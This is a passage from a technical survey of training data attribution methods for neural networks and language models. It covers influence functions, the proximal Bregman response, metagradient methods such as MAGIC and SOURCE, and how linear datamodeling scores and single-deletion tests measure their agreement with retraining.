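- **Proximity gap:** the effect of adding a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters, which is what damping does.
- **Non-convergence gap:** the effect of replacing the training loss with an objective that the finished model already minimizes. Without this change, continued training would also improve the model on everything it had not finished learning.
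- **Linearization error:** the effect of replacing the network's outputs with a linear function of the parameters and the loss with a quadratic.
- **Solver error:** the error from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately, here with LiSSA.

For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and averaged the distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data.

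| Network and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
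| Transformer, newspaper text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The networks have different kinds of output, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. The Transformer was a small two-layer language model trained for ten passes over the Penn Treebank. Its first three gaps make up 95% of the total, so neither a better solver nor a second-order formula would have brought the estimate much closer to retraining.

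In further experiments on handwritten digits, more damping reduced the solver and linearization errors but widened the proximity gap. Longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap. Deleting a large share of the data at once sharply increased the linearization error, so its small size in the table applies only to single deletions.

### The proximal Bregman response

After the first three changes, and before linearization and solver error enter, the chain reaches what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the finished parameters, whether or not training converged. The response to removing example $i$ is

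$$\theta^b = \arg\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{n} \ell(z_i; \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

$D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs $y$ on example $j$ have moved from the finished model's outputs $y^s$:

$$D_j = \ell_j(y) - \ell_j(y^s) - \nabla \ell_j(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

The first term of the objective is zero when the model's outputs stay the same, and it is never negative for the usual losses. For a language model, minimizing this term means training on the finished model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The second term pushes up the loss on the chosen example, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were.

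Leave-one-out retraining shows how the model would have turned out without the example. The proximal Bregman response shows how the finished model would change if someone made it worse on that example while disturbing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. For a logistic or linear regression trained to its minimum, with no damping, the two give the same parameters. For a deep network they can differ greatly. Retraining without a document could reveal that it steered the model towards one solution rather than another early in training. The proximal Bregman response could not reveal this, because it starts from the finished model.

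*If Influence Functions are the Answer* compares influence estimates with retraining from scratch and with the proximal Bregman response, on five networks trained on handwritten digits. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the changes in test loss after retraining was between −0.08 and 0.12. With the proximal Bregman response, it was between 0.52 and 0.99. With 20 deletions, a rank correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from zero, so the experiment could have missed a modest relationship with retraining but is unlikely to have missed a strong one.

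The retraining in this experiment also differs from the leave-one-out test because the networks without the example trained for 50% more epochs than the original, though they started from the same parameters and used the same batch order. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions can be more useful than retraining here, because the effect of the extra training is unwanted. But a test that trains both models for the same number of steps avoids that effect, so their argument isn't a reason to prefer influence estimates to such a test.

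They also tried removing the nuisance directly by continuing to train the finished network twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and subtracting one change from the other. On four datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they only continued training without the example. Influence functions thus partly predict whether a model that has already trained on an example needs to keep training on it, which is a separate question from whether it needed the example in the first place.

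Later work has largely adopted the new interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, introduces the proximal Bregman response as a way to define influence without the unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) correctly stresses that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact derivative of this response, not an approximation. But using the derivative to estimate the effect of removing an example still introduces linearization error.

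Many uses of influence functions don't require them to predict the result of retraining, but showing that an example was necessary does. Bae and colleagues randomly relabelled 10% of a set of digit images, then ranked the images by how much removing each one was estimated to change the loss on that same image. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels.

### Whether noise explains the poor agreement

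Schioppa and colleagues found in 2023 that influence estimates can also agree with retraining for only a short time. As training continues, the runs with and without the example diverge, and the estimate stops predicting the effect of removal even when both runs use the same randomness.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that influence functions predict an average effect over runs with different randomness, and that earlier tests used too few runs to measure that average. A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose that the true average effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, while the effect measured from one pair of runs has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. Even a perfect prediction of the averages would then have a correlation of only 0.10 with the single-pair measurements. The correlation would rise to 0.71 if each measurement were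 averaged over 100 pairs, and to 0.89 with 400 pairs.

Their experiment showed the same pattern. They trained a small network to predict concrete strength, deleted single data points, and retrained with new seeds. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero for single runs and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds.

However, the predictions in that experiment came from derivatives taken through the whole training run, not from influence functions, so the support for influence functions is indirect. In another experiment on the concrete data, influence-function predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 with those derivatives late in training. Even if both correlations held for the same deletions, the correlation between influence functions and retraining could be as low as 0.62.

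Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of derivative converge, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In their experiments, that component barely affected the predictions. The proof allows a non-convex loss but requires that training continue indefinitely with a suitably shrinking learning rate, that it settle at a local minimum, and that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions. A language model that trains for a fixed number of steps, often with only one pass over most of its data, may be far from this limit.

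The noise argument doesn't apply to tests with fixed randomness, so it can't be used to rebut Schioppa and colleagues or the experiments of Bae and colleagues, which matched the starting parameters and the batch order. But the poor agreement in those tests doesn't establish whether influence functions can predict the seed-averaged effect. Kwok and colleagues showed that two matched runs can diverge after a tiny change. A prediction can be wrong about each pair of runs and still be right about the average. Bae and colleagues retrained their Transformer only once per deletion, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues didn't test a language model, so neither experiment can show how well influence functions predict the average effect of deleting one document from a language model's training data.

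### Influence on a distribution of models

If every seed gives a different model, deleting an example changes a whole distribution of possible results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence as the difference between the two distributions:

$$\text{DistInf}(z_i) = \text{Diff}\big(P_D, \ P_{D \setminus z_i}\big)$$

$P_D$ is the distribution of a measurement, such as the loss on a query, over training runs on dataset $D$. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between $P_D$ and the distribution for runs without the example. The change in the mean gives the seed-averaged effect, up to its sign. The change in variance shows whether training becomes less predictable without the example. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must be moved overall to match the other, so it reflects changes in both the average and the spread.

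Influence functions can estimate these quantities with less compute than exact leave-one-out tests. One trains several models on the full data with different seeds, shifts each model's parameters by the amount the formula predicts for the deletion, and measures the shifted models on the query. The same models can be used for every training example. In a test on handwritten digits, this method identified examples whose deletion made the results vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed this.

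The choice of measure can change which data seem important. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 different random tenths of a dataset and retrained 50 times for each. They listed the most influential tenth of these removals, once by change in the mean and once by change in the variance. The two lists overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on the digits, about what chance would give. Each list has only two entries, so the comparison is rough. They also found that influence functions fell short of predicting the changes in variance, while derivatives through the whole training run did better.

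### Covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model. They give each set of parameters near $\hat\theta$ a probability that falls as its training loss rises and as it moves further away:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big( -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(z_j; \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2 \Big)$$

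The constant $\gamma$ sets how close the samples stay. If an example's weight in the sum increases, the average loss on the query changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between the two losses. Deletion reduces the weight by 1, so the predicted effect is

$$\Delta_i(q) \approx \text{Cov}\big( \ell(z_i; \theta), \ L(q; \theta) \big)$$

This is the local Bayesian influence function, with the sign reversed to describe deletion. If the sampled models that do worse on the training example also tend to do worse on the query, the covariance is positive and the example counts as helpful. Where the loss is close to quadratic, the samples follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss. The leading term of the covariance between the two losses is then the damped influence function, with damping $\gamma$. The full covariance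 also includes terms for the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula drops.

Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by starting at the trained model and taking many small training steps, each with added random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. At every step they record the loss on every training example and query. Each measurement needs only a forward pass, and the method works for any differentiable architecture. It can also score every pair of tokens separately. In Pythia 2.8B, "She" had a strong link with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

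The result's quality depends on the sampling, which is difficult for deep networks. Kreer and colleagues also multiply the training loss by a tuned constant, so the raw covariance isn't a calibrated prediction in nats. On the largest Pythia models they tested, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, which has to fit its curvature factors first. EK-FAC becomes more efficient with many queries because it can reuse those factors.

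The covariance method is fast but not yet as accurate on language models as some other methods. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and compared the results with each method's predictions. The covariance method scored 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings, while EK-FAC scored 0.221 and gradient similarity scored 0.198. On small image classifiers, the covariance method roughly matched EK-FAC. It also samples around a model that has already trained on the example, so it can't measure how the example affected the path of training.

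The two methods can give opposite answers about whether an example helped. When the query was a picture of a lemon, the covariance method scored pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different levels of detail, since oranges could help a model recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. But leaving out a given picture can't both raise and lower the loss on the lemon, and they did not retrain the classifier to find out which it does.

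## Differentiating through the whole training run

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it doesn't account for when an example appeared or what the optimizer did afterwards. A metagradient accounts for both because it is a derivative taken through every step of training. The metagradient with respect to an example's weight is the rate at which the query's loss would change if that example counted slightly more or less throughout that run.

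### Walking back through the steps

Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps. For plain gradient descent, the state is just the parameters. For Adam and its variant AdamW, it also includes running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient. Each update turns one state into the next:

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$$

Here $w$ contains the data weights. Let $f$ be the query's loss at the final state. An example's weight enters only the steps whose minibatches contain the example, but the effect of each such step passes through all the later ones. The chain rule adds up the contributions:

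$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w_i}$$

The second factor is the direct effect of the weight on one update. The first is the sensitivity of the final loss to the state which that update produced. At the end of training this sensitivity is simply the gradient of the query's loss, and every earlier one follows from its successor:

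$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}$$

The calculation therefore runs backwards, from the last step to the first.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. Example A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 4)^2$, and example B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current example's target, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. The model trains on A, B, A and B, in that order, and the output of interest is the final value of $\theta$.

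| Step | Example | θ after the step | Direct effect of A's weight | Sensitivity of the final θ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The metagradient for A is 0.75, so it predicts that deleting A would lower the final $\theta$ by 0.75. In fact, training on B alone ends at 1.5, which is lower by 1.00. Nothing is wrong with the derivative. As a function of A's weight, the final parameter is

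$$\theta(w) = 1.5 + 1.25w - 0.25w^2$$

and its slope rises from 0.75 at $w = 1$ to 1.25 at $w = 0$. The line bends because A appears twice: the further A moves the parameter on the first pass, the less it moves it on the second. If A appeared only once, the response would be a straight line here and the prediction would be exact. In a neural network even one appearance gives a curved response, since moving the parameters changes every later gradient.

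### REPLAY

The backward pass needs every state of the run in reverse order. A model with 86 million parameters, trained with Adam in single precision, has a state of about 1 GB, so saving every state of a 30,000-step run would take about 31 TB. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm, REPLAY, that avoids storing them all. It relies on deterministic training, which lets it recompute later states from an earlier one.

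1. Train the model, saving only the state at the start of each of $k$ equal segments.
2. Train through the last segment again, saving the starts of $k$ smaller segments within it. Keep subdividing until $k$ consecutive states are in memory.
3. Work backwards through those states, adding each step's contribution to the total.
4. Delete them and do the same for the stretch of training just before.

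This requires storing roughly $k \log_k T$ states and running the training steps about $1 + \log_k T$ times. For $T = 10{,}000$ steps, $k = 10$ requires about 40 stored states and five passes through training, while $k = 100$ requires about 200 states and three passes.

MAGIC, the attribution method of Ilyas and Engstrom, applies REPLAY to the data weights. One query scores every training example and in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, one query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long for one query, but more queries barely increase their compute, whereas MAGIC starts again for each. A thousand separate queries would take MAGIC as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The average loss over a thousand inputs counts as a single query, though,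 and takes no more compute than one input.

For testing one suspected example, retraining without it is better than running MAGIC because it takes less compute and measures the effect of the deletion directly. MAGIC is useful for searching a whole dataset for the examples that mattered to one query.

### Smooth training

Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training recipes often gave infinite metagradients, and that the finite ones were generally of little use. One cause is that Adam divides by the square root of a running average $v$ of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which is 500,000 when $v$ is $10^{-12}$. Adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ inside the root reduces the derivative to 500.

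More generally, MAGIC requires that small changes in the data weights change the metagradient only slightly. If a small increase in an example's weight changes the loss by some amount, doubling the increase should roughly double the change. Engstrom and colleagues test this by training three times, with no perturbation of the data, a small one, and one twice as large. They then check whether each parameter moved in the same direction with each increase in the perturbation, giving more weight to the parameters that moved most. For an image classifier, a wider network, a smaller final output and a different placement of the normalization layers all helped, but slightly reduced accuracy.

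Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest a simpler fix, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the steps after that. The data used in those first steps then get no scores. If developers trained a model with a recipe that isn't smooth, a researcher can retrain it with a smooth one and compute scores for the new model, but those scores may not hold for the original.

### How well MAGIC predicts removal

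Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness, and compared the measured losses with MAGIC's predictions. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over queries. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

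The language-model test used Gemma-2B, an open two-billion-parameter model from Google, fine-tuned on about 270,000 prompt-response pairs with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The queries were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size in nats, so they can be compared with a threshold. The researchers had to rescale the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions before plotting them on the same graph.

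The predictions became less accurate as the removed share grew towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to the same bending as in the one-parameter case, because the derivative describes the response near full weights and removing a fifth of the data is a large step away from them. Their near-perfect scores for small removals suggest that few other linear predictors could do better.

Still, 1% of the Gemma data is about 2,700 examples. Errors in individual scores can partly cancel when that many are summed, so a high LDS doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of the effect of deleting a single example. The experiment also didn't change the data used in pretraining, a much longer stage, so it can't show whether the model needed any pretraining document.

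### Approximating the run

SOURCE uses an approximation to save storage. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into a few segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The method needs only a handful of saved checkpoints (six in their experiments), whereas a full backward pass needs the state at every training step.

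The conference version of the paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, derives the effect of each segment from its number of steps $K$ and its learning rate $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, an influence function multiplies the example's gradient by $1/\sigma$. SOURCE multiplies it by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

If $\eta K = 10$, SOURCE and the influence function agree almost exactly at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 0.001, the influence function multiplies by 1,000, while SOURCE multiplies by only about 10, because the optimizer could not have moved the parameters any further in that many steps. Each later segment then multiplies the remaining effect by $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$. With the same numbers, a later segment removes nearly all of the effect at a curvature of 1 but only about 1% of it at 0.001. With only one segment, SOURCE is approximately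 an influence function with damping $1/(\eta K)$.

SOURCE handles each stage of training separately, so it can score a pretraining example after the model has been fine-tuned. It averages over possible data orders within a segment, and researchers can also average its scores over several training runs. It therefore estimates something closer to the seed-averaged effect, while MAGIC estimates the fixed-run effect. In tests on regression, image and text models, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages.

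### Many queries at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, from September 2026, takes a different approach to reducing the computation MAGIC needs. REPLAY starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training, and every later operation is linear in that gradient. If it starts from a weighted sum of many queries' gradients, it therefore produces a sum of their scores with the same weights. The method runs REPLAY on a small number of well-chosen sums and estimates each query's scores from the results, using one extra forward pass of differentiation per sum.

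The paper offers two rules for choosing the mixtures. MAGE is designed to recover all the scores with the least total error, and SPELL is designed to get the best LDS. The table shows SPELL's LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. The language model had 92 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

| Runs of REPLAY | CIFAR-10 classifier | TinyStories model |
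|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the compute, accuracy falls to well under half. That is still better than the alternatives tested with the same compute, but too imprecise to determine whether a given example was necessary. MAGE shows that a small total error can be misleading. With 100 runs on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, against 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.34. Total error depends mostly on the few queries with very large scores, so a method can estimate those well and the rest badly.

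### Optimizer, learning rate and length

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured three sources of error in methods that follow the training run: a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, approximations that make the calculation feasible, and hardware effects such as rounding, which were small.

The largest mismatch was the optimizer. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining runs that skipped an example in one update. The GPT-2 runs made three passes over the data, so the skipped example still appeared twice and was not fully deleted. The entries are rank correlations over 50 examples.

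| Model | Steps | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| GPT-2 | 96 | 0.00001 | 0.393 | 0.785 |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.321 | 0.672 |
| GPT-2 | 96 | 0.0001 | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer used in training roughly doubled the correlation in every row. The older formula did better on small image classifiers trained with plain gradient descent, so the gain comes from the match, not from AdamW itself.

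The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example. Each step adds a small error because the derivative approximates a curved response with a straight line, and a higher learning rate makes each error larger. Doubling the length of training halved the correlation at the higher GPT-2 learning rate but barely changed it at the lower one.

Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC. Their method approximates the curvature from gradients and, for the language models, tracks only random subsets of the parameters. These approximations add error, so the table overstates how much of the error comes from using a derivative. They also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. On small image classifiers, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. If the formula works as well for language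 models, it could be used to choose which scores most need checking by retraining without the example.

### A language model learning arithmetic

Runs of 48 or 96 steps are far shorter than pretraining runs. *MathaMAGICal*, from November 2026, tested MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. Each training example was a block of 512 tokens. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, verbal procedures, code traces, and primitive facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. The evaluation used 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order the models never saw in training. The larger model solved all 200 and the smaller one solved 189, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

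Differentiating through all 30,518 training steps of the 86-million-parameter model failed numerically. The running sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back. Even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the full run, and single precision can't represent numbers above about $10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Limiting the size of the running sensitivity made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 on one seed and 0.168 on another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets, too few to easily distinguish a correlation below about 0.59 from zero, so the scores might have modest predictive value that the test missed. The limit also meant that the scores were no longer exact derivatives. A larger constant inside Adam's square root might have reduced the growth, but at $10^{-4}$ and above the model no longer learned arithmetic at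 all.

Differentiating through short stretches of training worked much better. The researchers took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new blocks, and differentiated through only those steps. For each stretch, they then removed a random 1% of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, repeating this 48 times.

| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
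|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

Gradient similarity at a single checkpoint scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of this model. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller minibatches also lowered the LDS, but the experiments often changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so they can't fully separate the two effects.

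A window score covers only those 100 steps, and the effects within them were very small. In the first window, removing 256 blocks at once typically changed the query's loss by about 0.0003 nats, from a baseline of 0.342. No single block could have been necessary for meeting the threshold unless the loss was extremely close to it, however accurately MAGIC ranked the blocks.

### What the model needed as a group

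The researchers also deleted whole families. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes, starting from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems. They used three seeds for each deletion.

| Blocks removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| All worked examples | 0 |
| All primitive facts | 126 |
| All code traces | 139 |
| All verbal procedures | 144 |
| Random blocks | 148 |
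| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model could no longer solve even the 17 problems it had been able to solve before. With a threshold of 100, the worked examples were jointly necessary in this stage of training, and none of the other families was. It is less clear what they were necessary for, because only they were written in the test's format. Other models in the study that were trained on arithmetic solved up to 99% of a set of problems in one notation but at most 2% of the same problems in English. The model trained without worked examples may have kept some arithmetic but been unable to use it in the test's format.

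Removing any arithmetic family also lowered the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 43%, while random removal left it at 50%. That lower share could explain part of the loss from removing primitive facts. Removing code traces or verbal procedures is a fairer comparison because it lowers the share by the same amount. The model trained without primitive facts solved 13 to 18 fewer problems than the models trained without either of those. Removing web text raised the arithmetic share to 57%, which may explain why the model trained without it did best.

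MAGIC also gave extreme scores to blocks from the same families, but it didn't identify the families as helpful overall. When the skill was first appearing, worked examples and primitive facts were more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Individual blocks from these families moved the loss strongly in both directions, and their average score was close to zero. Someone who added up the scores could have concluded that the model didn't need worked examples.

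### From one run to the next

The family pattern recurred across training runs, but the ranking of individual blocks did not. When the researchers trained on the same blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or damping, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Across seeds, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.08.

This is compatible with an LDS of 0.99, because the retraining used to compute that figure keeps the same randomness as the original run. A score can accurately predict a block's effect in one run without predicting its effect in another. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects language models' values, used several seeds because, in a pilot, MAGIC scores from a single seed could contain noise that the method's internal validation did not detect.

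Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate fixed-run predictions over many seeds gives an accurate prediction of the average. The low correlations make this expensive. Suppose that each run's scores are the sum of a part shared by all runs and an independent part, and that two runs have a correlation of $\rho$. The average over $k$ runs then has a correlation with the shared part of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

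With $\rho = 0.05$, one run gives 0.22 and 20 runs give 0.72. Reaching 0.90 takes about 81 runs. Each run is equivalent to three to five trainings, so a single query requires the equivalent of roughly 240 to 400 trainings. If the true correlation is zero, every block has the same average effect, and no number of runs will produce a meaningful ranking.

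## How influence estimates are scored against retraining

Most of the accuracy figures cited so far, from MAGIC's 0.97 for Gemma-2B to EK-FAC's 0.221 for a small Pythia model, are linear datamodeling scores (LDS). Researchers compute an LDS by removing many training examples at once. Other tests remove a single example, and some of those that take the least compute remove none.

### The linear datamodeling score

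An attribution method gives each training example $i$ a score $\tau_i(q)$ for a query $q$. To compute the LDS, the experimenter takes four steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, $S_1, \dots, S_M$, all of the same size.
2. Train on each subset, usually with several seeds, and average the models' outputs on the query. Call the average $\bar f_q(S_m)$.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
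4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by measured output, and correlate the two rankings.

$$\text{LDS}(q) = \text{Spearman}_{m}\Big( \sum_{i \in S_m} \tau_i(q), \ \bar f_q(S_m) \Big)$$

The published score is usually the average over many queries. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 small models on each of 100 random halves of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. EK-FAC scored 0.394, LoRIF 0.343 at its best setting, LoGRA 0.312 and gradient similarity 0.058.

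The LDS is appealing because each retrained model tests the scores of all 232,585 training examples at once. But the test uses only sums of those scores, which can hide or magnify errors in individual scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a single badly scaled score can ruin a method's LDS.

Adding up the scores of individual examples also ignores how the examples interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with four groups of training examples, where the model succeeds only if it trains on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 0.25, so the predicted total for any two groups is 0.50. But four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The Shapley values are exact, but the LDS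 is undefined because rank correlation can't be calculated when every prediction is the same.

The same loss of accuracy occurs in real training runs. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on subsets of eight groups of data and fitted several models to predict the results. One fitted model's direct predictions for each subset had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the measured results. When they reduced that model to one score per group, the LDS was 0.386.

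### How much of a low score is noise

Seed noise in the retrained models lowers the LDS even of a method that predicts the averages perfectly. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between the subsets' true averages. With $R$ seeds per subset, a method whose true correlation is $\rho$ will appear to have a correlation of

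$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the rank correlation was always within about 0.02 of it in the experiments. The last two columns of the table show the formula's values for a perfect method.

| Model and data | λ | Ceiling with one seed | Ceiling with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
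| BERT, question-answer pairs | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Noise can therefore explain much of a low LDS on CIFAR-10 but little of one on GPT-2. EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2 with five seeds, and would have scored only about 0.48 without noise. The GPT-2 models all started from the same pretrained checkpoint, which probably keeps $\lambda$ low.

Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate $\lambda$, and with that estimate an experimenter can reproduce a five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer trainings. A second correction removes a bias that comes from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Even with these corrections, the LDS still measures how well an influence estimate predicts the effects of large removals.

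### The two copies again

In the invented case of A, its copy A′ and the distinct example B, the leave-one-out effect is 0 for each copy and 0.20 for B. When each example's effect is averaged over all subsets of the other two, it is 0.25 for each copy and 0.20 for B, so the two methods rank the examples in opposite orders.

Which set gets the better LDS depends on the size of the subsets:

| Subsets used for the LDS | Average contributions (0.25, 0.25, 0.20) | Leave-one-out effects (0, 0, 0.20) |
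|---|---|---|
| All subsets with one example | 1 | −1 |
| All subsets with two examples | −1 | 1 |
| All eight subsets, of any size | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When each subset contains only one example, a copy never appears with its duplicate, so both copies look valuable. A subset with two of the three examples is the full dataset with one example left out, so the leave-one-out effects are correct for these subsets by definition. When subsets of every size count equally, the average contributions score higher than the leave-one-out effects.

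An LDS on random halves thus gives higher scores to methods that estimate what an example adds to a much smaller dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom's tests of MAGIC, which removed 1% of the data, came much closer to deletion from the full set. If each example stays in with probability 0.99, a copy's average contribution is 0.005, clearly below B's. Anyone using an LDS as evidence about necessity should check what share of the data the experimenters removed.

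### Deleting one example at a time

A pointwise test compares scores with leave-one-out effects. The experimenter picks some examples, retrains the model without each one in turn, and correlates the measured effects with the scores. In the two-copies case, scores equal to the leave-one-out effects would get a correlation of 1, and the average contributions would get −1.

Li and colleagues tested influence estimates against retraining with matched GPT-2 runs. They used 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103 as the whole training set and chose 50 of them at random for deletion. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each lacked one, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Every run made three passes over the data. They used 487 blocks of validation text as queries and measured a deletion's effect on each query as the rise in that query's loss, averaged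 over the 50 seeds. They also averaged the influence scores over the 50 full-data models.

For each query, they computed the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of deleting each of the 50 sequences. The table shows the average over queries.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

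These estimates clearly carry information about single deletions. But if scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.397 means that in about 64% of pairs, the sequence with the higher score helps the query more, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The true agreement could be somewhat better, because an average over 50 seeds still contains noise. It could also be worse in practice, because most people have one trained model to compute scores from, not 50, and a sequence among billions has a smaller effect than one that makes up a thousandth of the training set. The confidence intervals are too narrow for a general claim because they reflect the choice of queries but not the choice of the 50 sequences.

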